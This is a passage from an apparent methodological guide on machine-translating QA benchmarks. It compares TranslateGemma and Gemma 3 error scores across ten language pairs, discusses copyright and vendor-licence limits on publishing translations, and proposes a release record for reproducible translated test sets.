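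The loss in quality depends on the language. For ten language pairs, professional translators marked the errors in translations by two sizes of TranslateGemma and by Gemma 3. The scores count errors weighted by severity, so lower is better.

| Language pair | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| English to German | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
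| English to Marathi | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| English to Korean | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| English to Swahili | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| English to Chinese | 6.3 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| English to Serbian | 8.7 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Czech to German | 10.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| Japanese to English | 13.4 | 15.7 | 11.6 |

The same rater scored all three systems on each document, so the scores within a row are comparable. Comparing rows is riskier because the raters and texts differ. The smaller model is only slightly worse than the larger one in Italian, but its error score in Serbian is almost twice as high. A team whose computer can run only the 12B model should therefore test it in each language before relying on it.

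The Japanese result matters most for question answering because many reference answers are names. TranslateGemma did worse than the general model it came from, and Google traced this to mistranslated names, although other kinds of error became rarer. Its English translation of a Japanese passage could therefore read more smoothly but be less useful as context than a clumsier one with the right names.

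Google compares TranslateGemma only with Gemma 3, so the report doesn't show how much quality a builder loses by using it instead of DeepL or Google's own service. The loss may be very small for German and larger for Serbian. In a 2023 comparison by Wang and colleagues, people preferred GPT-4 to Google Translate and DeepL, so a dedicated service isn't necessarily better than a language model, but all of those systems have changed since.

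The loss of coverage is more definite, since TranslateGemma supports 55 languages and Google Cloud advertises 189. The human ratings are for excerpts of about 12 sentences at most, and the training texts had no more than 512 tokens, so anyone building a test set would probably have to split long articles. TranslateGemma could also give Google's models an advantage on the resulting test, because it is based on Gemma 3 and was trained on Gemini's translations, but nobody has measured this effect.

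For most builders, a reasonable plan is to use whichever translator does best on a reviewed sample, publish the frozen text, and make a second version with a fixed version of an open-weight model. Others can then use the frozen text for rescoring and the second translation, which they can regenerate themselves, to check whether a conclusion depends on the translator.

### Whether the translations may be published

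Others can check and reproduce a translated test set only if its builder can publish the translations. That depends on permission from the owner of the source text and from the provider of the translation system.

Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors have the exclusive right to authorise translations of their work. Open licences give that permission in advance, often with conditions. HotpotQA's CC BY-SA 4.0 licence lets anyone adapt and share the dataset if they credit the source and use the same licence. Barati and colleagues therefore released XHotpotQA under that licence too. News articles and recent novels usually have no such licence, so a builder who uses them needs permission or an exception in national law, even for machine translation.

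La Malfa and colleagues reported in 2023 that hosted language models mostly came with commercial licences, some of which let the company keep customers' requests and use them to improve its models. A builder who sends contexts, questions and answers to such a service for translation may be giving the test to a company whose models will later be evaluated on it. Sending only the contexts reduces the risk but brings back the errors that come from translating the parts separately.

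Vendors change their terms, so the builder should save a dated copy and check whether the terms allow publication of the output, whether they restrict what others can do with it, and whether the vendor keeps the text. In 2023, for example, the licence for Meta's LLaMA models forbade the use of their output to train other models. Many published test sets contain output from DeepL, Google or Microsoft, but that doesn't mean the current terms allow it.

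Open weights also come with terms. Users have to accept Google's licence before downloading the model, according to Google's *TranslateGemma model card*. The Decoder's *Google's new open TranslateGemma models bring translation for 55 languages* explains that the licence allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, but anyone who passes the model on has to pass on the terms too, and Google prohibits some uses. These terms concern the model, so a builder still has to read what the licence says about the text it produces.

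If the translations can't be published, the builder can release the source IDs, the code, the checksums and each model's result on each item. Other researchers can then check the arithmetic, but to test a new model they have to translate the text again, and if they use a hosted service they will probably get a different test.

### A release record

Because models change, Wang and colleagues published every output with its exact time and a log of changes. A translated test set needs a similar record with a few more fields. The examples in the table are invented and describe a Finnish version of a 500-item English set.

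| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | ID, full text and licence of every item | `kivisaari-017`, two English sentences, CC BY-SA 4.0 |
| Translator | Service or model, with the identifier in the request and in the response | TranslateGemma 27B, with a checksum of the weight files |
| Date | Start and end of the run, and the time of each request | 3 December 2026, 14:02 to 16:40 UTC |
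| Settings | The full prompt and every setting, including defaults | Temperature 0, limit of 2,048 tokens, prompt version 3 |
| Random choices | The seed and the choices that came from it | Seed 4127, with a list of the selected items |
| Segmentation | How the builder cut the text and put it back together | One request per context, with numbered sentences |
| Raw output | The exact text from the translator, before any cleaning | Stored beside the final Finnish text |
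| Failures | Every failed request, the retries and the result | 3 of 500 failed, 2 worked on retry, 1 item removed in every language |
| Corrections | The old text, the new text and who changed it | Reviewer changed *turvetta* to *tervaa* in item 17 |
| Checks | Program, version, prompt, threshold and result for each item | GPT-5.2 flagged 100 items |
| Error rate | Items reviewed and share damaged, for each language | Finnish, 120 reviewed, 11.7% damaged, margin 4.4 points |
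| Scoring | Program and version, and the judge model and its date | Token F1, version 1.4, splitting at spaces |

Services such as DeepL don't name their models, so researchers have to record the date and keep the raw output in place of a model identifier. Recording the time of each request also helps if a vendor switches models during a run.

The builder should record failures by comparing the finished file with the list of source IDs, since a log can miss some, as XHotpotQA's did. Measuring error rates for each language takes more work, but it lets a reader use the formula for damaged and sound items to estimate how much of a low Finnish score comes from the translation.

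Few people will read the whole record, so its most important parts should be reported with the score. SacreBLEU, a standard scoring tool for machine translation, prints a short signature of its settings beside each result, and Marie and colleagues note that two scores with identical signatures are comparable. A test-set builder could likewise ask users to report a checksum of the frozen file and the version of the scoring program. If two papers report Finnish accuracy with different checksums, readers will know that the models were not tested on the same file.
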